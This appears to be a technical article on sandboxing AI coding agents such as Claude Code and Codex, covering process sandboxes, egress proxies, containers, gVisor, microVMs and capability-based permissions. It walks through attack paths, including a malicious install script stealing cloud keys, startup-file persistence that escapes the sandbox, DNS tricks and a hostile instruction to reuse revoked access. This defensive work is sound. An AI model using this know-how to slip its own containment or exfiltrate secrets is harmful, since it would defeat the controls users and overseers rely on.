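Codex's Linux sandbox originally relied on Landlock. OpenAI (2026) says it added bubblewrap as an option in February to isolate files more uniformly, allow read-only directories inside writable ones, and control the network more finely. Read-only directories inside writable ones are awkward to set up in Landlock because a right granted on a directory extends to everything below it. Bubblewrap became the default in March, starting with Codex 0.115, according to the change notes for OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026). Landlock remains as a fallback for machines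 where bubblewrap doesn't work.

### Letting some network traffic through

Blocking all of a command's network access is easy, but a coding agent often needs to download a package or fetch documentation. The kernel identifies destinations by IP address, and large services often change their addresses or share them with unrelated sites. Allowing only `registry.npmjs.org` therefore requires an egress proxy, a program that works with hostnames. It runs outside the sandbox and handles all traffic that leaves it.

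Anthropic released Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025 with this design, described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). On Linux, a connection goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code starts the proxy on the user's machine, outside the sandbox, and starts the command in a network namespace with no route out.
2. It sets environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which tell programs to send their traffic to a proxy.
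3. When npm wants to download a package, it sends the proxy a request to connect to `registry.npmjs.org`. A relay program called socat carries the request out of the namespace.
4. The proxy checks the hostname against the user's lists of allowed and denied domains.
5. If the hostname passes, the proxy looks up its address, makes the connection and relays the data. By default it doesn't decrypt the data, so it knows the destination but not the contents.

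On macOS, Seatbelt takes the place of the network namespace by blocking every connection except the one to the proxy.

Before it connects, the proxy also checks the address that a hostname resolves to. Whoever owns a domain chooses that address, so an allowed hostname could lead to a private service on the user's own machine or to the metadata service that supplies many cloud servers with credentials. Claude Code's proxy therefore refuses a hostname that resolves only to local addresses, with an exception for `localhost`. Codex's proxy has a similar check and also blocks addresses on private networks by default. OpenAI cautions that the check reduces the risk from hostile domain records but doesn't eliminate it, because an address can change between the check and the connection.

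The environment variables only tell programs where the proxy is. The sandbox enforces the limit by removing every other route to the network. Most database drivers, for instance, ignore the variables and try to connect directly, so they fail inside Claude Code's sandbox even if the user has allowed the host. A malicious program that ignores the variables on purpose also fails to connect directly.

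### Native Windows

Claude Code has no sandbox for native Windows and runs commands there unconfined. Users can get the Linux sandbox by running Claude Code in WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. Codex also works in WSL2, but OpenAI has built a native Windows sandbox for it, which InfoQ (2026) reported on in June.

Windows has no ready-made tool that suits a coding agent, according to *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* by Wiesen, one of the OpenAI engineers who worked on the sandbox. The Windows AppContainer system provides strong isolation, but it is designed for applications whose access needs are known in advance, while an agent may run a shell, Python, a package manager or any other program on the machine. Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, so it would separate the agent from the user's project and tools, and it isn't available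 on Home editions of Windows.

Windows attaches a token to each process to record its identity and rights. OpenAI's Codex starts commands with a write-restricted token, so Windows allows a write only if both the account running the command and a separate identity that Codex created for the sandbox have permission to change the file. Codex gives that identity write access to the workspace, except for a few protected directories.

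Restricting network access was harder. In the first version, Codex set the proxy variables to an address where nothing was listening and placed dummy versions of programs such as `ssh` ahead of the real ones. This stopped many ordinary tools, but any program could still open a connection directly, so Wiesen calls the protection "advisory". Windows Firewall could block such connections, but it couldn't apply a rule to the special identity in the token.

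The current version therefore runs commands under one of two extra user accounts, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. An administrator has to approve the setup. Codex still offers a version that doesn't need administrator rights, but its network isolation is weaker.

### What Claude Code and Codex allow by default

The table compares the defaults for local work. The entries for Claude Code come from Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* and related documentation from October and December 2026. Except in the first two rows, its entries describe the sandbox after the user has turned it on. The entries for Codex come mainly from OpenAI's documentation of May 2026, and Codex has had many releases since.

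| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | Off | On |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | Native sandbox |
| Where commands may write | The working directory, a temporary directory, and directories the user has added | The workspace, including temporary directories such as `/tmp` |
| What stays read-only there | Claude Code's settings, shell startup files, git's hooks and configuration, and some other files | `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`, with everything in them |
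| What commands may read | Most of the disk, including `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws/credentials` | Files almost anywhere on the disk |
| Network | Only through the proxy, with an empty list of allowed domains | Off |
| When a command needs a new host | In manual approval mode, the command waits while Claude Code asks the user | Codex asks the user for approval |
| When a command hits another limit | The command fails, and the model may ask to rerun it outside the sandbox | Codex asks the user for approval to go beyond the limit |

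Codex's default also depends on the folder. Codex recommends write access in folders under version control, where a user can undo changes, and read-only access in others.

When Claude Code's sandbox is on, most sandboxed commands run without approval unless the user chooses otherwise. If the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands outside the sandbox by default. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it exit instead, which is safer for unattended work that relies on the sandbox.

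Both products let commands read far more than they can write, because compilers, libraries and other tools are spread across the disk. Wiesen treats broad read access as a requirement. The extra Windows accounts couldn't read the user's personal directory, so the setup program gives them permission. The drawback is that commands can also read passwords and keys. Anthropic's description of the defaults names two locations that hold such credentials, and Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to hide.

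Users of either product can narrow this access. A Claude Code setting blocks sandboxed commands from reading the home directory and other places with personal files, while keeping the project readable. Codex's newer permission profiles, which were in beta in July 2026, let a user block access to the entire disk and then restore it for the workspace and a minimal set of system files.

Some files inside the workspace are read-only so that one command can't loosen the limits on the next. If a command could edit Claude Code's settings, it could grant new permissions or add a hook, which Claude Code would run outside the sandbox. Git hooks pose a similar problem because git runs these scripts automatically, even when the user works in an ordinary terminal.

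Codex's default sandbox blocks writes to the whole `.git` directory. A commit has to write there, so an agent can't run `git commit` inside the sandbox. Claude Code blocks writes only to the hooks and configuration in that directory, so an agent can normally commit without leaving the sandbox.

Codex has two network settings. `network_access` controls whether commands can use the network at all. `network_proxy` restricts them to approved destinations, but only when `network_access` is on. If a user turns on only `network_access`, commands have unrestricted access to the internet.

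Users can also apply these sandboxes to programs other than the agent's shell commands. Anthropic publishes the software behind Claude Code's sandbox as a separate open-source package, which can confine a local MCP server. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example of doing the same with the `codex sandbox` command. A tool server can therefore keep its narrow list of operations and run without the user's full permissions.

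### A malicious package under both sets of defaults

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a charting library to a project, and one of the library's dependencies is malicious. When the agent runs `npm install`, npm downloads the packages and runs the attacker's installation script. The script reads `~/.aws/credentials`, where Amazon's command-line tools store the keys to the user's cloud account, and tries to send the keys to a server the user has never heard of.

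In a new installation of Claude Code, with the sandbox off, the only obstacle to the theft is the request to approve `npm install`. The user wants the library, so they have good reason to approve it. The script then runs with the user's full access, and the theft succeeds.

With the sandbox on and manual approval mode selected, `npm install` starts without a prompt. The list of allowed domains is empty, so Claude Code prompts the user before the command connects to `registry.npmjs.org`, and the user approves the connection. npm saves the packages inside the project, where the sandbox lets it write, though it might also need permission to use a directory outside the project. It then starts the malicious script, which inherits the sandbox's limits.

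The script can read the credential file because the default limits on files don't cover it, but the network limits stop the theft. A direct connection to the attacker's server fails because the script has no route to it. If the script uses the proxy instead, the proxy holds the connection because the server isn't on its list, and Claude Code asks the user whether to allow it. If the user says no, the keys stay on the machine.

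This still depends on the user noticing that the second hostname differs from the first, and someone who has just approved the registry might approve the next request out of habit. The `strictAllowlist` setting makes the proxy refuse unlisted hosts without asking. It matters even more in `bypassPermissions` mode, where Claude Code skips most approvals and the proxy allows connections to unlisted hosts unless the user has turned on a strict list or explicitly denied the host. With the other defaults unchanged, the theft would succeed in that mode even with the sandbox on.

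Codex stops the sequence earlier because its default sandbox has no network access, so npm can't download the malicious package. If the package were already in the project, its script could read the credential file but couldn't send it anywhere.

But the user still wants the library, so Codex asks for approval to go beyond the limit, and the outcome depends on how the user gives npm access to the network:

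- If the user lets `npm install` run outside the sandbox, the malicious script runs outside it too. None of the limits apply, and the theft succeeds.
- If the user turns on `network_access` alone, the script still can't write outside the workspace. It can read the keys and connect to any server, so the theft succeeds.
- If the user also turns on `network_proxy` and allows only the registry, npm can download the packages, but the proxy refuses the connection to the attacker's server.

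Codex's default is stricter than Claude Code's, but many users will have to relax it to install packages. For them, allowing a short list of registries through the proxy is safer than repeatedly approving commands to run outside the sandbox.

In both products, a rule against reading `~/.aws` would stop the script one step sooner, and would still protect the keys if the user later allowed too many hosts. Keys can also be in environment variables. Claude Code's sandboxed commands inherit its variables by default, including any secrets, so the user has to specify which ones to remove or replace with placeholders.

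The network limits would still be necessary with better file limits. Even if the script could read only the project and basic system files, the project may contain private source code, which npm and its scripts need to read. With an open network, the script could send that code to the attacker.

Network limits alone are not enough either. Claude Code lets a user turn off the file limits and keep the proxy. Although the script could not then send the keys it read, it could change a file that runs later, such as a shell startup file. The next time the user opened a terminal, the attacker's code would run outside the sandbox with normal network access. Anthropic recommends turning off the file limits only for software that the user trusts not to expand its own access. Restricting writes to the workspace protects the startup file, but the script can still change project files that the user may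 later run outside the sandbox.

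## When does an agent need a container or a virtual machine?

The operating-system sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex start with the user's own machine and block parts of it. A container or virtual machine starts almost empty, and the user decides what to add. If nobody puts `~/.aws/credentials` inside, a malicious install script can't find it there. A virtual machine also has its own kernel, so code that exploits a kernel flaw doesn't immediately gain control of the host computer.

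A process sandbox with sensible file and network limits is usually enough for supervised work on a developer's own project. A container or virtual machine makes more sense when the agent runs without approval prompts, needs to build containers, or works with code that may be malicious.

### Putting the whole agent inside

Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines only shell commands, which is not enough for unattended work. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* (November 2026 version) recommends running the entire program inside an isolation boundary when using `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns off approval prompts.

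If the harness itself runs inside a container or virtual machine, it has the same limits as the commands it starts. A file edit is restricted in the same way whether the model uses a built-in tool or a Python script. The limits also apply to hooks and local MCP servers that the harness starts, so a faulty tool server can't read the user's home directory unless the container or virtual machine has access to it.

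Enclosing the agent doesn't require a container. Anthropic's separate sandbox package, still a research preview in November 2026, can run the whole Claude Code process under the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits as the built-in sandbox. But the user has to let the harness connect to the model provider and write to its own configuration directory. The package protects some configuration files by default, and Anthropic advises users to block writes to the rest so that the agent can't loosen the limits on later sessions.

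Running an agent in a container or virtual machine does not change what the model provider receives. Claude Code sends prompts and the files it reads to the provider wherever it runs.

### What each boundary shares with the host

#### Containers

A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, other processes and the network. On Linux, it uses the same kernel namespaces as bubblewrap. It also has an image, a packaged filesystem with its own tools and libraries, so it doesn't need the host's.

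A container still uses the host's kernel, which carries out the container's system calls and enforces its limits, so a program that takes control of the kernel can escape those limits. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents in virtual machines, says that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. Filtering system calls with seccomp leaves less of the kernel exposed. But a filter that suits most programs has to allow most calls, as the gVisor project points out, and a coding agent may run almost any program.

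A container is not clearly better than a process sandbox at protecting against a kernel flaw. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) considers containers weaker than small virtual machines but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, because that depends on the attack. People have found ways to escape containers, and researchers now measure how well AI models can find them.

Containers take longer to start than process sandboxes. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports that a trivial command on an ordinary Linux workstation took about 6 milliseconds in the paper's own process sandbox and roughly 44 times as long in Docker, the most widely used container software. An agent can run dozens of commands a minute, so starting a new container for each would cause noticeable delays. Keeping the whole agent in one container limits the startup delay to once per session.

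#### gVisor

gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program, written in Go, that reimplements much of Linux. When a confined process asks for its process number, for example, gVisor answers from its own table without involving the host. When it does need the host, gVisor makes a limited set of system calls itself and never passes the original call through.

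To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both gVisor's kernel and the host's, which share no code. The drawback is that programs can't use Linux features that gVisor hasn't reimplemented.

Intercepting system calls also takes time. An account of gVisor's use at the Chinese company Ant reports an overhead of about 800 nanoseconds per call, compared with about 70 for a native call (gVisor, 2021). gVisor has since changed its default interception method, so current figures may differ. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, calculations run at full speed, and programs that make many small system calls slow down the most.

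*Caging the Agents* (2026), which covers healthcare agents running under gVisor, reports 2 to 5 milliseconds of extra delay when opening a network connection and 20 to 40 per cent more overhead for sequential file reads. The paper treats this as negligible because each model response takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. That reasoning applies less well to a coding agent, since a build or test run may read thousands of files between two responses.

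#### MicroVMs

A virtual machine has simulated hardware and boots its own kernel, called the guest kernel. A hypervisor on the host controls what the machine can reach. Programs inside send their system calls to the guest kernel, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel gains control of the virtual machine. To reach the host, the attacker would need another flaw, in the hypervisor or in the software that simulates the devices.

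Conventional virtual machines start slowly and reserve a lot of memory. A microVM leaves out most of the simulated hardware so that it starts faster and uses less memory. The best-known example is Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud service Lambda. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that each microVM starts running application code in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory, and that one host can create up to 150 of them a second. Firecracker has no BIOS or PCI devices and can't boot arbitrary kernels.

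The 5 MB is only the overhead, and compilers and tests still need as much memory as they would anywhere else. The sandboxes that OpenAI hosts for developers' agents come with 1 to 16 GB of memory. Firecracker also needs a Linux host with hardware virtualisation, so it doesn't run natively on a Mac or a Windows PC.

The table gives approximate start-up times from Wang and Zheng, who measured only Sandlock and Docker themselves.

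| Boundary | Kernel that handles the agent's system calls | What a flaw in that kernel exposes | Start-up | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's | The host | 6 ms (Sandlock), 30 ms (bubblewrap) | The user has to block unwanted access to the host's files |
| Container | The host's | The host and its other containers | 300 ms (Docker) | Disk space for images |
| gVisor | gVisor's own | gVisor's process, with the host kernel still to break | 200 ms | Slower file and network access, some missing Linux features |
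| MicroVM | A guest kernel | The virtual machine, with the hypervisor still to break | 100 ms (Firecracker) | Memory for each machine, hardware virtualisation |

These times cover only starting an environment, which may not yet contain what the agent needs. *Readie* (2026) gives the example of a data-analysis script that can't run until the sandbox has the right Python package, which may have to come from remote storage. Preparing a large project takes far longer. In the forum thread *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, a user with an Elixir project reports set-ups of 13 minutes or more on OpenAI's cloud machines. In an hour-long session, a difference of 200 milliseconds between two boundaries doesn't matter, so the user can choose between them based on security and compatibility.

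### Dev containers

A dev container is a Docker container that a code editor such as VS Code manages, with the project mounted inside. A team can keep the container's definition in the repository so that everyone gets the same tools and limits. Anthropic and OpenAI publish examples with a firewall that allows connections only to approved destinations. Anthropic considers its example suitable for running Claude Code without permission prompts.

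OpenAI is more cautious about turning off Codex's sandbox and approval prompts inside a dev container, and recommends it only for trusted repositories. A malicious project could steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex login. The login is there because the harness runs inside the container, which is a disadvantage of enclosing the whole agent. A proxy outside the enclosure can hold the login instead, as with Docker's microVMs.

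A process sandbox inside the container would add limits on individual commands, but Docker may block the kernel features that the sandboxing tool bubblewrap depends on. In that case, Claude Code needs a weaker version of its sandbox, and OpenAI suggests relying on the container alone.

Adding a container definition to a repository also doesn't force developers to use the container. Claude Code runs equally well outside it, so an organisation that wants to require the container has to control what developers can install on their machines.

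### Docker Sandboxes

Many projects use Docker for builds and tests, so an agent working on them needs Docker. Giving the agent's container access to the host's Docker service would let the agent get around its file limits. Running a second Docker service inside the container usually requires elevated privileges, which weaken the container's isolation.

Docker Sandboxes, which Docker launched in April 2026, avoids both problems by giving each agent a microVM with its own Docker service. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the agent can use `sudo` inside the microVM to install system packages or change settings, because the boundary is the hypervisor, not the agent's user account. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) explains that the company wrote its own virtual machine software because Firecracker supports only Linux.

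Docker advertises fast starts without giving figures. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), an account by one user, compares the same build inside and outside the microVM. The build took 1 minute 29 seconds inside and 1 minute 45 seconds outside, a difference the user attributes to normal variation. One run of each suggests that the overhead is small for this kind of work, but can't establish that there is none. The user also spent half an hour on a compatibility fault. On an Apple computer, a library expected 4 KB memory pages while the virtual machine used 16 KB pages, so the build reported a failure after producing correct output.

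Each sandbox keeps its own copies of Docker images, which can use a lot of disk space. According to Docker's *Architecture* page, installed packages and other files also remain until the user deletes the sandbox. Stopping the agent does not reset it, so a malicious package installed in one session will still be there in the next.

How well a Docker sandbox protects the project depends on how the user shares it:

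- With a direct mount, the default for `sbx run`, the agent edits the real project on the host, and its changes appear there immediately.
- In clone mode, the agent can read the host's repository but edits a private copy. The user fetches the agent's commits and decides whether to merge them.
- Without a mount, the agent gets no project from the host and works only with files inside the virtual machine.

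With a direct mount, the agent can change git hooks, build scripts and editor settings, which may later run on the host, outside the microVM. Claude Code's process sandbox protects git hooks, so in this respect it is safer than a microVM with a direct mount. Docker recommends treating the agent's changes like a pull request from an untrusted contributor, and warns that changes to git hooks don't show up in `git diff`.

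Clone mode closes this gap, but the agent can still read everything in the repository's directory. That includes files git ignores, such as `.env`, where developers often keep passwords and keys.

Tool servers may also run outside the container or virtual machine that holds the agent. When local MCP servers are registered through Docker's gateway, Docker starts them on the host, where they have the host's permissions, and tells users to treat them as trusted. Someone who moves an agent into a microVM partly to contain its tool servers could therefore confine the shell but not the servers. In a dev container, by contrast, the servers that Claude Code starts run inside the container.

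### Codex cloud's two phases

A hosted agent runs on the provider's machines, so it can't reach the user's SSH keys, browser profile or other projects unless the user supplies them. OpenAI's hosted version of Codex also separates preparing the project from working on it. OpenAI's documentation of May 2026 describes this sequence:

1. Codex creates an isolated container, clones the user's repository from GitHub and checks out the chosen branch.
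2. In the setup phase, a script installs the project's dependencies. It has full internet access and can use secrets that the user has stored for the environment, such as a token for a private package registry.
3. Codex removes those secrets before the agent starts.
4. In the agent phase, the model edits files and runs commands. By default, it has no internet access.

The separation keeps the elements of Willison's "lethal trifecta" from occurring together. While the container has network access and secrets, the model isn't running, so hostile text can't steer it. By the time the model starts reading issues and documentation, the secrets have been removed and its commands can't send anything to an attacker's server.

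The two phases protect setup secrets from the agent but not from the software that setup installs. A malicious package's install script still runs during setup with internet access and possibly with the secrets. It can do less damage than on a laptop, because it can find only what the user put in that environment. Users can reduce the damage further by storing only the secrets that setup needs and giving them as few rights as possible.

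Codex removes only values that the user has stored as secrets. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex Cloud Environments* (2026), ordinary environment variables remain available throughout the task, so the agent can read an API key stored as one. A setup script could also copy a secret into a configuration file, and the copy might remain after Codex removes the original.

An agent working offline can't download a package it discovers it needs. The user can add the package to the setup script or give the agent some internet access. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an allowlist with a preset for common package registries and code hosts. Users can also restrict requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the types meant for retrieving information. This blocks ordinary uploads, but the allowlist still matters because a web address can carry data, as the attack on Notion's agent showed.

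Codex saves the prepared container for up to 12 hours to avoid repeating a slow setup, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex Cloud Environment Configuration* (2026). When Codex reuses the container, an optional maintenance script can update the dependencies. A new task may therefore start with software, including malware, that an earlier setup installed.

Other hosted environments have different network defaults. Claude Code's cloud sessions run in virtual machines with a proxy that allows a preset list of destinations. Sandboxes in OpenAI's Agents API had unrestricted outbound access by default in October 2026. Anyone moving an agent to the cloud should check the network setting, because a sandbox doesn't necessarily restrict network access.

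### What a disposable environment can undo

If an agent breaks its tools or installs something suspicious in a container or virtual machine, the user can delete the environment and start again from a clean image, which is much easier than finding every change on a laptop. Giving each task its own environment also prevents one task's mistakes from affecting the next and lets several agents work at once without overwriting each other's files.

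A snapshot saves an environment partway through a task, so the agent can try a risky change and return to the saved state if it fails. Resetting the project with git takes fewer resources, but *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that this restores files without resetting running processes. For instance, a development server might still hold data in memory from the abandoned attempt, which could make the next test fail.

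Saving processes as well takes longer. According to *DeltaBox*, a Firecracker snapshot takes 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds to create and 120 to 700 milliseconds to restore. That is fast enough for an occasional checkpoint, but the time adds up if an agent explores hundreds of alternatives. Separate environments can also take a lot of storage. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* that individual images for thousands of software tasks may need up to 6 TB. They used one shared image of about 1.1 GB and let the model install what it needed, which saves storage but requires network access while the model is working.

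Deleting the environment doesn't undo changes the agent made outside it. If a sandbox mounts the project directly and the agent deletes uncommitted work, deleting the microVM won't bring that work back. Docker's claim in its launch article that there is "nothing to roll back on your host" is therefore wrong for direct mounts. The user would still have the work if the sandbox had used clone mode, or if a recent commit had been pushed somewhere the agent couldn't alter.

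Snapshots have the same limit. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) notes that even a snapshot of the full machine leaves out external state. Restoring one doesn't close a pull request or reverse a change to a remote database. The restored agent may also have no record of making the change, so it could repeat it.

Deleting a disposable environment does not recover data that has already left it. If the agent can read a secret and the network rules let it contact a suitable destination, the secret can leak from a microVM just as it can from a process sandbox. Docker's default list of allowed destinations includes broad entries such as `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services, and Docker suggests removing those that a project doesn't need. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends keeping long-lived credentials out of the environment and revoking any that may have leaked.

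## What would capability-based permissions add?

A container or a microVM limits what an agent can reach, but the programs inside it usually share the same access. In the example of the malicious package, npm needed the package registry and the project directory, so the installation script that npm started could use both. With capability-based security, each program begins with no access, and whoever starts it supplies a reference to each file, directory or connection it needs.

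Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces capabilities to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn, and researchers have since built several operating systems around them. Experiments from 2026 suggest that capabilities can stop a coding agent from using access it no longer needs. But someone has to decide what each task requires, and most existing programs are written to open files by name, so a coding agent can't simply switch to capabilities.

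### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* makes the classic argument for capabilities with a "nearly true story" about a compiler that destroyed billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler saved statistics about its use in a file called STAT in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called BILL.

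Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

Hardy explains why the obvious fixes fail. The compiler could refuse to write output to its own directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse to write to BILL specifically, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its own authority and the user's, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority, and access to things other than files also had to be controlled.

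The compiler acted for both the company and the user but could not specify whose authority each write should use. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority more precisely, as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a door that opens automatically for the right people, without a key. For example, a Unix program opens a file by giving only its name, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under.

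A coding agent is in a similar position to the compiler. A prompt injection can make it act for an attacker, and it does everything with the user's authority.

### Combining the name and the right

With capabilities, the user could not have tricked the compiler in this way. Whoever installed the compiler would give it a capability for STAT, and a user who wanted debugging output would supply a capability for the output file. Each capability identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler never handles a file name, so a user without a capability for BILL could not make the compiler write to it.

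Programs can't forge capabilities. A program gets one by creating a resource or by receiving the capability from another program. It can often pass on a narrower version, such as a right to read instead of a right to read and write. In the model that Miller and colleagues favour, a program also needs a capability for the recipient before it can pass anything on, so a program with no connection to an attacker's process can't pass anything to that process.

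Some researchers thought that nobody could withdraw a capability once a program held it. Miller and colleagues describe a solution that Redell published in 1974. Suppose Alice wants to lend Bob access to a file. She creates a forwarder that relays requests to the file, gives Bob a capability for the forwarder, and keeps the ability to switch the forwarder off. When she switches it off, Bob still holds the capability, but the forwarder no longer relays his requests. Anyone Bob gave the capability to also loses access.

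In a capability system, each running process also has its own set of rights, even when the same user runs them all. For example, npm could have a connection to the registry while the installation script it starts has none.

### File descriptors, Capsicum and WASI

An open file in Unix already works much like a capability. When a program opens a file by name, the kernel checks the permissions and returns a file descriptor, a small number that the program uses for later reads and writes. The program can pass the descriptor to another process, which can then use the file without opening it by name.

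Both of these commands compress the same file:

```
gzip notes.txt
gzip < notes.txt > notes.txt.gz
```

When gzip receives a file name, it uses the user's authority to open the file. The shell can instead open the input and output files and give gzip the descriptors, much as the user would give Hardy's compiler a capability for the output. However, gzip still has the user's ambient authority, so it could open other files by name.

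A descriptor also carries broader rights than it appears to, since even a read-only one lets a program try to change the file's permissions. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues) describes an extension to the FreeBSD operating system that deals with both problems. A program first opens what it needs and then calls `cap_enter`. After that, it can no longer open files by their full path or connect to network addresses, but it can keep using the descriptors it already has. Any process it starts inherits these restrictions, and neither can switch them off.

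Capsicum divides the rights on a descriptor into about 60 kinds, so a program can pass on the right to read a file without the right to change its permissions. A directory descriptor gives access only to what is below that directory. For example, a program with a descriptor for `/lib` can open `libc.so.7` but not `../etc/passwd`.

WASI applies the same principle to programs in WebAssembly, a portable format that runs inside a host program. According to WASI's *Security* page, such a program starts with no access to the outside world and can do only what the host explicitly allows. WASI's stated aim is to keep a program from gaining access just by naming a resource. Rust Digger's *WASI capabilities* explains that with WASI, someone can run untrusted code with access to chosen directories without changing file permissions or account settings.

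### How current agent sandboxes differ

The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex attach a list of permitted paths and hosts to a process and its descendants. A program still opens a file by name, and the attempt succeeds if the list allows it. Because every program has ambient authority within those limits, these sandboxes are not capability systems.

The lists also tend to outlast the need for them. According to Anthropic, when a Claude Code user answers "Yes" to a command that wants to reach a new host, that host stays open for the rest of the session. If the user approves an upload site for one command, a different command can send data there later in the session.

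Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model called the classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, comes closer to a capability system. Since version 2.1.271, when the agent asks to run a command, it can list the extra hosts the command needs. For `npm install`, the list might contain only `registry.npmjs.org`. The classifier reviews the hosts and the command together. If it approves them, Claude Code gives that command alone access to those hosts and removes the access when the command ends.

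If a command tries to reach a host that neither the sandbox nor the command's own list allows, Claude Code refuses the connection without asking anyone and gives the agent the hostname. The agent can then request the command again with that host added to the list. Hosts the user has explicitly denied stay blocked, and a strict allowlist disables the per-command lists.

With this system, an upload site that the classifier approves for one command is no longer open to the next. But the permission is still a list shared by a group of processes, so during `npm install` a malicious script can reach the registry as easily as npm can. The system also covers only hosts, so the set of writable directories stays the same between commands unless the user changes it.

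### Access that outlives its purpose

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines agents that keep access they needed for only part of a task. It describes PORTICO, a program that sits between the model and its tools and checks each request.

Suppose an agent has to add an optional timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`. PORTICO needs a contract for the task, which in simplified form might look like this:

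```
at the start:
  src/api.py                    read, write
  tests/test_api.py             read, write
on request, until the tests pass:
  src/serialization.py          read, write
  tests/test_serialization.py   read
never:
  notes/packaging.md            read
  requirements.txt              write
  any network host
```

The task then goes as follows:

1. The model tries to read the packaging notes, perhaps because something in the project suggested it. PORTICO refuses.
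2. The model requests access to the serialization file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues a handle, such as `g0001:r1`, which the model can use from its next step. The request itself doesn't read or change the file.
3. The model reads and edits the file through the handle.
4. The tests pass. PORTICO closes the grant and removes the handle from the options it shows the model.
5. If the model tries the old handle again, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

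The paper calls these "resource-and-effect capabilities" because each one covers a particular kind of action on a particular resource. It specifies the tool, the privilege (such as reading), the resource, the type of effect, the purpose within the task and the phase of the work. A handle ties this description to one grant and to the period in which that grant is valid. PORTICO allows an action only under these conditions:

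```
no global rule forbids it
AND it fits the current phase
AND (the contract allowed it from the start OR an open grant covers it)
```

PORTICO checks every handle against its own record of open grants. The model may still have a file's name after the grant closes, but it can't open the file with the name alone.

A grant closes only after a trusted event, such as the success of tests that PORTICO itself launched, a signal from the workflow software, or a person's decision. If the model writes that it has finished the part of the work the grant covers, PORTICO only logs the text. Reopening a closed grant takes a new trusted event, such as a person's approval or the start of a new phase, and a request from the model doesn't count as one.

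#### What the tests found

Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO mainly with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small open model. The tests covered 68 controlled tasks in three groups, with five runs of each. The table compares PORTICO with unrestricted access, a fixed allowlist, a conventional sandbox, and a version of PORTICO that never grants anything beyond the initial access.

| | Unrestricted | Fixed allowlist | Sandbox | PORTICO, no grants | PORTICO |
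|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with forbidden resources as lures: runs with a violation | 100% | 82% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Coding tasks that may need extra access: success | 97% | 97% | 97% | 21% | 87% |
| Same tasks: runs that stayed within the contract | 92% | 92% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Tasks with hostile or misleading context: success | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Same tasks: runs that stayed within the contract | 69% | 70% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

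PORTICO's perfect safety scores are partly a matter of definition, because the same contract determines what it blocks and what the scorer counts as a violation. The scores are good evidence that PORTICO enforces its contracts, but not that the contracts are right. The sandbox did badly on the first group because it couldn't distinguish local files the task required from other local files.

Another experiment isolated the effect of revocation by comparing PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same times but never revoked them. In this experiment, by Santos-Grueiro, both versions completed all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reread a file it no longer needed, PORTICO always refused, while the other version always allowed it.

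In six more cases, the model received a hostile instruction to reuse an old handle to write a file, tamper with git or connect to a network host. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the version without revocation blocked none. These tests set up each misuse deliberately, so they show that revocation works but not how often an agent would misuse an old grant in practice.

Hiding forbidden actions from the model seems to matter less than refusing them. When PORTICO showed the model a broad range of actions but applied the same checks, it still blocked every forbidden action. With the broad range, the model made more forbidden requests in one set of tests (84 compared with 67) but fewer in another (39 compared with 48).

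Revocation also makes some tasks fail. A supplementary test used contracts for real Python projects with several model set-ups. PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of contract and set-up, while a version that kept every grant open for the whole task succeeded in all 42. Some contracts closed a grant too early or provided no way to renew it, and sometimes the model didn't request a new one.

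The main test on real projects used 14 tasks on well-known Python libraries, such as Flask and Requests, and found no difference in safety. The agent completed every task without a violation under all six set-ups, including unrestricted access. Grants can evidently work on real code, but in these tasks there were no violations for PORTICO to prevent.

PORTICO also depends on checking an action before it happens. It tries to identify the files, hosts and packages that a shell command will affect. If it can't classify the command, it blocks it or requires explicit approval. A script that has already started can open files without going through PORTICO, so the design still needs a sandbox underneath. The version that users can install is itself an MCP server, so it adds another tool catalogue, with tools for requesting access and for using files through handles.

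### Other designs for agents

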